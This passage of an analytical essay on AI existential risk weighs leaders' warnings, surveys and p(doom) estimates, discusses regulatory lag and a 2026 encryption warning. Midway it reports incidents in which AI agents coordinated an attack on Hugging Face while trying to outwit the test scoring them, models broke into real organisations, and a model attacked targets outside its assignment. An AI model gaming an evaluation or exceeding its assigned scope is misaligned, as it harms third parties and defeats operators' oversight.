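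In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison in support of acceleration and ignore the qualifications. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, and had studied it as one part of a more complicated ethical view. In his opening note to the paper, he says he had originally planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk as well. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his 2014 book, already says that concern for existing people favours speed, so the argument is not a complete change of mind.

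The surgery comparison has a more basic weakness. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of 8 billion people. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch, so even a fully informed public would disagree about when to launch. Many people also want their children to outlive them. Bostrom fairly answers that young people want their parents to live too, but his calculation leaves out some people's wish for humanity to continue.

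Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher one. Better safety techniques might then encourage such people to launch a system they would otherwise have held back, so spreading those techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

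### What each case supports

Shulman, Thornley and Jones mainly ask how much money to spend, while Bostrom asks how long to wait. Their conclusions are compatible. A government that cared only about its living citizens could spend heavily on safety so that they got the benefits of superintelligence sooner and at less risk. It could also support a pause of several years if the risk were high and falling.

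Such a government would care about more than existential risk. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore much more urgent for living people than its share of existential risk suggests.

The case for giving existential risk near-absolute priority depends on counting future generations. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent every death, so a ten-year delay means 620 million people die who would otherwise have lived. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay must lower the risk of extinction by about 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If future people count too, a reduction of about six in a million is enough, even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives.

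Shulman and Thornley think a government that fully accepted this second calculation would impose extreme burdens on its citizens, and that voters would remove it from office. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to abandon even slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They therefore want longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and to persuade people to pay voluntarily for projects that mainly help future generations. If Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each, that would provide $1.65 billion for refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild.

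They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. For example, suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the second removes only a quarter of a point.

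This argument is convincing for pandemics, where useful measures are fairly cheap. It is weaker for AI, because nobody knows whether affordable research can solve alignment in time. If it cannot, the most effective measure may be a very long halt to AI development, which would also demand some of the greatest sacrifices from people alive today. Most of them would die before a 50-year halt ended, so unless the risk stayed very high, only concern for later generations could justify a halt that long.

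## How much a technology leader's warning counts as evidence

How much to spend on AI safety and how long to delay superintelligence depend on how large the risk is. Nobody has measured it, so many people go by what the heads of AI companies say. A leader's warning is a reason to worry more only if the leader would have been less likely to give it had the danger been small.

### What a warning adds

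Suppose Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk from AI is high. She then hears a leader warn about it. She believes leaders would give such a warning with probability 0.8 if the risk were high, and with probability 0.4 if it were not, because some people worry easily and others have something to sell. Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.04 ÷ 0.42, or about 10%.

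If she thought leaders seldom raised false alarms, and changed the 0.4 to 0.1, the answer would be 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or about 30%. The warning is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often she thinks leaders would warn when there was little to fear.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. A belief of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Dividing 0.8 by 0.4 gives 2, so the warning doubles the odds, making them 2 to 19. With 0.1 in place of 0.4, it multiplies them by 8.

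A warning is therefore strongest as evidence when it comes from somebody who usually has reason to reassure people. Suppose Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, would warn with probability 0.2 if the risk were high and 0.01 if it were not. A warning from him would raise Anna's 5% probability that the risk is high to about 51%, while his actual reassurance lowers it only to about 4%. Mustafa Suleyman, who called existential risk a distraction in 2023 and defended the latest warnings in 2026, is closer to this case than Elon Musk, who has given much the same warning since 2014.

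### What leaders know, and who becomes one

Leaders of frontier labs see models before the public does, and they hear about failures that their companies have not announced. This makes them good sources on what AI can do now and perhaps on what it will be able to do in a year. Forecasting extinction also requires predicting how governments, armies and rival companies will behave over many years. Running a company gives no special training in that, and may even be poor training for it, because investors and employees like leaders to sound confident.

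People who start AI labs tend to have expected powerful AI beforehand. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the danger at between 5% and 50% in 2011, a year after the company began. When several lab heads say that AI will be enormously powerful, their agreement is partly due to selection, since people who expected little from AI would not have founded AI labs. Selection does not explain everything, because Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also built large AI labs and don't share the fear.

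A much smaller example shows how strong selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the talk, their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The Harvard audience was mostly self-selected, though the surveys also differed in wording and year.

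The same caution applies to the insiders who spoke out in the autumn of 2026. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he found absurdly high. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers admit that they approached people through their own contacts, that people with something to say were more willing to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

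Jacob Coxon supports Gates's claim that executives are more afraid in private than they admit. In a post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many of them soften their words for the press. He worked at two of the labs, so he was well placed to hear them. If he is right, we can be more confident that the executives are sincere, though we still don't know whether their warnings are correct.

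### Many signatures, few observations

More than 350 people had signed the 2023 statement on extinction when it appeared, but their signatures are not independent evidence. If they were, and each one doubled the odds, ten would raise Anna's estimate from 5% to 98%, and nobody should be persuaded that easily.

Many of the signatories had read the same books, worked at the same few companies and talked to one another. If one of them would have signed whenever a respected colleague did, whether or not the warning was true, that person's signature adds no evidence beyond the colleague's. A long list shows that the worry extends beyond a few eccentrics, but the 350 signatures are closer to a handful of independent observations than to 350.

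Experts' estimates of the risk can influence one another. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking account of other people's views. That is a sensible response to colleagues who disagree, but if everybody does it, the published figures move closer together and their agreement becomes weaker evidence than it looks.

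Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives an extreme example of agreement based on shared sources. He put the question from the 2023 researcher survey to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk does not think the models reached their answers independently. They learned from much of the same text, including reports of earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. When models draw on the same sources, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what those sources already provide.

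### What leaders mean by p(doom)

In the industry, "p(doom)" means a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The table lists some of the best-known estimates from technology leaders.

| Leader | Date | What he said | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dario Amodei** | September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None |
| **Elon Musk** | March 2024 | About 10–20% that AI ends humanity | None |
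| **Sam Altman** | October 2025 | Above zero, and big enough to take seriously | None |
| **Demis Hassabis** | February 2024 | Above zero, and worth careful research | None |
| **Yann LeCun** | April 2024 | Below 0.01%, less likely than extinction by asteroid | None |
| **Andrew Ng** | 2023 | One in 10 million that AI causes extinction | A century |
| **Jensen Huang** | September 2026 | 0% that the world ends | 2030 |

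These figures don't measure the same thing. Things could go "really, really badly" without anybody dying, for instance under a permanent dictatorship, so Amodei's 25% is compatible with a much lower chance of extinction. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at about 20%. Either number could accurately be reported as his p(doom), so the wording of the question matters a lot.

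The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers one decade. If the danger stayed at 10% per decade, it would add up to 65% over a century, so Hubinger is far more worried than Toby Ord, who gave 10% for the whole century. Other estimates, such as Geoffrey Irving's 50%, apply only if somebody builds superintelligence. If Irving thought there was a 40% chance of that happening this century, his overall figure for the century would be 20%, plus whatever danger he saw in weaker systems.

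Many speakers avoid numbers. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). That sounds more urgent than his 2023 estimates, but the wording doesn't show whether he now thinks the danger is more likely or just expects it sooner.

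### What researchers and forecasters say

People who respond to a survey at least answer the same question. The organisation AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, beginning in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports its survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The most quoted question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%.

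AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing those it had invited by mistake. The median answer had doubled to 10%.

| Who answered | Date | Number of people | Outcome | Median |
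|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers (AI Impacts)** | 2023 | 1,321 for this question | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| **AI researchers (AI Impacts)** | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| **AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute)** | 2022 | Some of the 80 experts who took part | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| **Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute)** | 2022 | 89 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% |
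| **Leaders and thinkers in existential-risk work** | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

Opinion shifted less between the two AI Impacts surveys than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The researchers gave the later answers well before the AI incidents of 2026, so their views may have changed since.

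People also misreport what the researchers were asked. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median view was about a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". But the researchers' 10% also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

A common complaint about the 2023 survey is that it overstates the risk, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organiser answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of people who started the survey finished it. She also reports that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%.

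This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure probably owes little to expertise. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates, but argues that they are still useful because many people had assumed that nobody who works on AI is worried, and the survey shows otherwise.

The researchers also gave inconsistent forecasts of AI progress. As a group, they thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the organisers asked about the automation of every occupation instead, the group put the even chance at 2098. The two questions differ slightly, but a gap of 56 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

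The researchers also disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI scientists, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern about AI, according to Portfolio. However, a person can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about something else from day to day.

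The Forecasting Research Institute used a different method in 2022. It ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, debated their estimates over several months. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as nearly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

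Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, which few technology leaders have. But that record comes from questions that resolve within a year or two, and they underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the same tournament, their median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate of extinction risk as the neutral answer, though it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

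The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts on AI. Its median member expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. We would expect this gap if labs attract the most optimistic forecasters, or if their leaders know something others don't. A careless reader can also misread the panel's results. In *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for rewording a result it had presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario.

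In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study's broad definition of catastrophe makes this result look far more alarming than those of the other surveys. As IDM explains, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, or very great damage to democracy or privacy, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

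### Musk's dated predictions

Few leaders have made enough dated forecasts for anybody to check. Musk has made many, and most of the deadlines have passed:

- In November 2014 he wrote that something seriously dangerous could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most.
- In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.
- In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.
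- In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in less than five years.
- In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

The two Tesla forecasts were wrong. The forecast for 2025 was closer. By then AI could beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but it still couldn't do most people's jobs unaided. The first forecast is vague enough to argue about, though no AI disaster on the scale Musk feared had happened by November 2024.

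Musk has been better at judging the direction of AI than its timing. In 2014 he took seriously a technology that many computer scientists thought would stay harmless for generations. His predicted dates have been too early, but researchers have made the opposite mistake. In 2016 they estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and eight years later their estimate was 2042. It therefore seems reasonable to discount Musk's deadlines heavily without dismissing the danger he describes.

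No technology leader can have a good record of predicting human extinction, because someone who predicts it every year will be wrong every year except possibly the last. Past survival is therefore weaker evidence against a warning than it first appears, but for the same reason, nobody has earned trust on this question.

### Evidence that needs no trust in leaders

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence than any of these opinions. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the first report did not come from an AI company describing its own product as dangerous.

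OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Smartmania, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them and to outwit it. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know what was happening, according to insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. An investigation that a company invites is less independent than one it cannot refuse, but these findings are more believable because they embarrassed OpenAI.

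On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In a simulation, this version attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. No real company was at risk, and the public version of Astra has the safeguards. But the comparison suggests that this behaviour does not automatically become rarer as models improve.

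Together these cases show that AI agents can exceed their instructions, coordinate in large numbers and do real damage before their operators notice. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that this happened only in staged experiments.

The 2026 incidents do not show that AI will cause extinction. OpenAI regained control of its agents, and there is no sign that hurting people was their goal. To threaten humanity, a system would have to keep going against determined opposition, hold on to enough computers to run, gain a way to kill or govern people, and have a goal that made this worthwhile. None of the incidents tested those later steps.

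Bayes' rule helps explain why people who agree on the facts still draw different conclusions from them. Someone who thinks badly secured tests would produce such incidents anyway might give them a probability of 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.5 if it is not. The incidents would then raise that person's belief that the risk is high from 5% to only about 6%. Someone who had expected a careful lab's training to prevent them, and used 0.6 and 0.1, would move from 5% to 24%. More reports of the same kind won't settle this disagreement. Incidents where the containment was good and the agents tried hard to defeat their operators would be more useful evidence, because the two groups expect different results.

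### The encryption warning of 2 December 2026

Technology leaders gave a warning in December without being able to share the evidence behind it. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations on 2 December to replace their encryption as soon as possible. The companies had received private briefings on discoveries that researchers had made with AI. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of internet traffic, wrote, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He confirmed that the company had heard something important but said he could not yet give all the details.

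Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Quantum computers could in theory solve such problems quickly, so cryptographers have designed replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that should resist them. Prince suggested that AI might break the old methods before quantum computers do. Asked what was vulnerable, he named RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, which together protect bank transactions, private messages and most websites.

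The US government published two statements that day that seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government secrets, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance did not say anybody had broken the existing algorithms.

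Both statements could be true. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. This endangers a secret that has to last for 20 years, even if nobody can decode it today, but not a card payment that matters for a few minutes. This is only one possible explanation, and the agencies did not give enough detail for outsiders to confirm it.

There were also reasons for doubt. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an attack by one of its models on lattice cryptography, which underlies some post-quantum methods, and had said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems. The attack could not easily explain an urgent call to adopt post-quantum methods, so some cryptographers suspected another, undisclosed discovery. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had seen no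 evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, though they also thought businesses should upgrade quickly.

The eight companies may all have been relying on the same briefings, so they don't count as eight independent sources. The NSA's agreement adds more evidence because the agency employs many cryptographers who could check a claimed discovery for themselves, and it has less to gain than Cloudflare from selling internet security. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves, fell by as much as 14% the next day, but its price reflected what traders had heard, so the drop was not separate evidence that the mathematics had failed.

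Secrecy can be legitimate in such a case. The day before the warning, Prince told Nolan for *‘This isn’t over’* (2026) that researchers who broke modern encryption would have to share their results very carefully with critical parties before publishing them. Publishing a working attack immediately would help criminals as well as defenders. But someone with no evidence could use the same excuse, so outsiders have to rely on the speakers' reputations until the details come out.

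Organisations could follow this advice without trusting Prince much. They already needed to change their encryption because of quantum computers, so if he was wrong, they would mostly have done necessary work early. A company or government that stopped developing AI because of a false alarm would lose much more. The encryption warning will also be easier to check. Once the companies publish what they found, cryptographers can test whether it works, and the public will learn whether these leaders' private knowledge justified their alarm.

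## Whether governments regulate new technology a decade late

Companies could act on the encryption warning at once, but a government usually needs a law before it can compel an AI company to act. Technology leaders complain that such laws come too late, often citing a figure of ten years. That figure seems to come from Elon Musk's remarks about seat belts, in which he made a narrower point.

### What Musk and other leaders said

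Musk told American state governors in July 2017 that AI was a rare case in which regulation should come before the harm. "By the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late," he said, as Morris reports in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (2017). In the transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he says that normally a lot of things go wrong, the public protests, and "after many years" the government sets up an agency, but he doesn't specify how many years. He said car crashes and faulty drugs had harmed some people, but AI could harm society as a whole.

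On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, Elon Musk said the car industry had fought off seat-belt rules for "more than a decade" although the evidence for belts was obvious, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. He said of AI, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous." He was using seat belts as an example of a delay that would be too long for AI, and he did not claim that all regulation takes ten years.

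The number of years Musk cites for seat belts has varied. In 2019 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that people had known "for a decade or more" how many lives belts would save (transcript, *Elon Musk*). In a later conversation with Rogan, probably in February 2021, he said carmakers had fought belts "for ten to twenty years" (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*).

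Three other leaders are vaguer, and none of them says that governments are ten years behind on AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compares government to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in that time, but he puts the first government responses "at least a year" behind. Gates said in September that governments were "way behind on this one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates compares AI to alien intelligence in movies*, but gave no number of years. Roddy Lindsay, who founded the health start-up Zabit, wrote after GPT-4 came out that regulation "generally takes years or even decades".

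### Four ways to measure the delay

Somebody who says the law is late could mean any of these:

1. Too much time passes between the invention of a technology and the first law about it.
2. Too much time passes between the first harm and the law.
3. Too much time passes between the proposal of a rule and its enforcement.
4. Officials know much less than the people who build the technology.

Musk's remark to Rogan comes closest to measuring the delay from the first harm. It also fits the usual idea of regulatory lag, the time between a technology becoming dangerous and binding rules taking effect. But a technology can be dangerous before it hurts anyone, so the first harm may be too late a starting point. Amodei mostly complains about how long a proposal takes to become law.

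The gap in knowledge is a separate problem from delay, because a government can be slow to regulate a technology it understands or quick to pass a bad law on one it doesn't.

### Seven earlier cases

Each period in the table ends at the first major national rule, or at the international treaty for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

| Case | Invention or discovery | First clear harm | Rule | Years from invention | Years from harm |
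|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seat belts in cars (US)** | 1886 (the car) | 1899 | 1968 | 82 | 69 |
| **Aviation (US)** | 1903 | 1908 | 1926 | 23 | 18 |
| **Safety tests for new drugs (US)** | – | 1937 | 1938 | – | 1 |
| **Nuclear energy (US)** | 1938 | 1945 | 1946 | 8 | 1 |
| **Recombinant DNA (US)** | 1973 | None known | 1976 | 3 | – |
| **Embryo research (UK)** | 1978 | None agreed | 1990 | 12 | – |
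| **CFCs (worldwide)** | 1928 | 1985 | 1987 | 59 | 2 |

In Musk's own example, seat belts, the delay ranges from two to 69 years, depending on where the count begins. American cars had to have belts from 1968, which was 69 years after a car first killed somebody in the United States. Doctors had urged carmakers to fit them since the 1930s. According to Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the Modern Seat Belt*, Nash was the first to install them at the factory, in 1949–50, Ford and Chrysler began to offer them in 1955–56, and Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959. The federal rule came about 18, 12 and 9 years after those dates. Congress passed the law behind the rule in 1966, two years before belts became mandatory.

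"Ten to twenty years" therefore fairly describes the time between carmakers selling seat belts and the government requiring them. But seat belts already existed during that delay. Nobody has yet invented a comparable safeguard for superintelligence, so even a quick AI law might have nothing reliable to require.

A rule can also fail after it takes effect. According to Air University, fewer than 15% of drivers wore their seat belts even after the federal rules took effect. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that regulators then pushed carmakers toward a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front buckled up. Congress soon barred regulators from requiring it. Musk told Fridman that the industry's resistance had probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, but an earlier rule would have saved far fewer unless people had also worn the belts.

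Aviation is the other slow case, though many American aircraft makers and airlines wanted the 1926 law because the public did not trust unregulated planes. Both Musk and Amodei hold up the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model. Congress did not create it until 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people.

Drug and nuclear regulation count against the claim that governments take a decade to respond to harm. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new medicine in a poisonous liquid and killed more than 100 people. Within a year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, though reformers had been trying to pass such a bill for five years. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after Hiroshima. It acted quickly largely because the government had built the bomb itself, so some officials already understood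 the technology. Most expertise in AI, however, is in private companies.

Two of the rules came before people agreed that the technology had caused harm. American guidelines on recombinant DNA took three years, though they applied only to laboratories that received federal research money. Britain passed a law on embryo research 12 years after the birth of the first test-tube baby and six years after an official committee proposed one. Nobody had been injured in the meantime, but opponents of the research thought that destroying embryos was a harm.

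CFCs are the most useful comparison for AI because the warning came long before anyone could see the damage. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but countries did not agree on binding international limits until the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 13 years after the warning and only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole.

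The median delay in the table is 17.5 years from invention but only 2 years from the first harm, and neither is close to a decade. Seven famous cases can't settle whether governments are slow, because the result depends on which cases are chosen. Cars and aeroplanes suggest that they are, while nuclear energy and recombinant DNA suggest otherwise. Any list of finished laws also leaves out the technologies that governments still haven't regulated. Lindsay's example is privacy, on which the United States had no general federal law after more than 20 years of public discussion.

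Modern AI resembles cars more than recombinant DNA because so much money is at stake. But AI changes faster than either, whereas car design changed slowly enough that a seat belt designed in 1959 still worked in the cars of 1968.

### How long one agency takes to make a rule

Researchers can measure the time from proposal to rule more systematically than the time from first harm to rule. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 58 important rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months (7.75 years) from publicly starting work to issuing the final rule, including about 39 months after it published a proposed text. The fastest rule took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

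More than a quarter of the OSHA rules took over ten years, according to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee. The same testimony includes an example of the harm such delays can do. Two years after a federal safety board asked OSHA for a rule on combustible dust, a sugar dust explosion at a Georgia refinery killed 14 workers.

But OSHA is unusually slow. It takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard, and two to five times as long as some other federal agencies, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Taking a decade is therefore common at OSHA but probably much less common at other agencies.

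The average also leaves out the years in which workers were getting hurt before OSHA began work on a rule, and any time that Congress spent on the underlying law. It also excludes rules that OSHA had not finished, such as one on silica dust, which the agency had been working on since 1997 and did not issue until 2016.

GAO found that deadlines seemed to help. Congress or a court had set them for nine of the 58 rules, which took 55 months on average, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Part of the difference may come from which rules were given deadlines, and Congress excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps. Still, the difference suggests that a legislature can control some of the delay. Experts and officials blamed much of the rest on procedural requirements, changing priorities and the demanding standard that courts apply, though the procedures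 and the court standard also protect people from careless rules.

### What officials know

A faster procedure will not help officials who don't know what to test for, which was Musk's reason in July 2026 for preferring review by rival labs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk wanted the reviews to start immediately, because AI was changing so fast that even six months would be a long delay.

A former White House staff member who worked on AI policy raises a similar worry in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written that June. He says that nobody he knows in the Trump administration has any experience of frontier AI. The government had just hired somebody from the industry to run its AI testing centre, and senior officials fired him within days. He also complains that officials were holding back new models without knowing what standard a company would have to meet. If he is right, ignorance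 made officials too strict, or at least unpredictable, rather than slow.

Governments' lag in regulating new technology has more to do with hiring than with time. Britain's government, for example, employs people able to examine the newest models at its AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's Astra before its release. But an expert regulator still needs legal power to act on what it finds.

### Why early and late rules are both difficult

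In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, businesses and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, so he recommended technologies and policies that could be corrected later.

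Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not ask for strict laws in 2023 and 2024. The company thought AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know exactly how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. A law written then might have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic instead supported rules requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Lawmakers could use this evidence to write better-targeted laws later.

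That approach was a reasonable answer to the lack of knowledge, but it works only if the first clear evidence of danger arrives well before a catastrophe and lawmakers then act quickly. By Amodei's own account, Congress can take several years to act, while powerful AI might be only a year or two away.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives two reasons why law falls behind technology. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, he argues that many laws assume a technology will stay much as it was when legislators wrote them, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to make changes.

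OSHA's history supports his point about static laws. For two years after its founding act took effect in 1971, the agency could adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure, so it quickly acquired a large set of rules. GAO found in 2012 that the vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of new machinery. The evidence on whether OSHA has become slower is mixed. Its average time to finish a rule rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

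Marchant's remedies include regular reviews and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The CFC treaty shows that reviews can work. Its first version required only partial cuts, but governments had agreed to review the evidence and later tightened the limits to a nearly complete ban.

### The case against acting early

The libertarian magazine *Reason* replied immediately to Musk's 2017 speech. *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* accused him of adopting the precautionary principle, which in one version forbids any action with uncertain and potentially dangerous consequences. The magazine summarized the principle as "Never do anything for the first time." It accepted that superintelligence might be a long-run risk, but saw no reason to slow down systems that could soon drive cars, diagnose illness and translate languages. It also noted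 that people were already working on safety, including at OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found.

Nine years later, this reply looks partly right. Musk had been impressed by AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. A law written for such systems might have missed the language models that worry people most today. But the reassurance about OpenAI now looks misplaced, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

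*Reason* also did not discuss the more modest part of Musk's proposal. He told the governors that the first step was for government to gain "insight" into current research, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. He also wanted regulators to hold companies back until the regulators were satisfied that AI was safe. An agency that only studied the research would have cost little and banned nothing, and it would have given officials several years to learn about AI before ChatGPT.

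Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to a new agency. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, he proposed educating the public and researching AI systems that could monitor other AI systems.

People who want faster regulation can share *Reason*'s worry about premature rules. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*, quotes David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, as saying "we are too slow to keep up with technology". He added that rules based on the AI of 2023 would be obsolete in two years and probably hold back innovation. Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, made a similar point about laws going out of date before they take effect.

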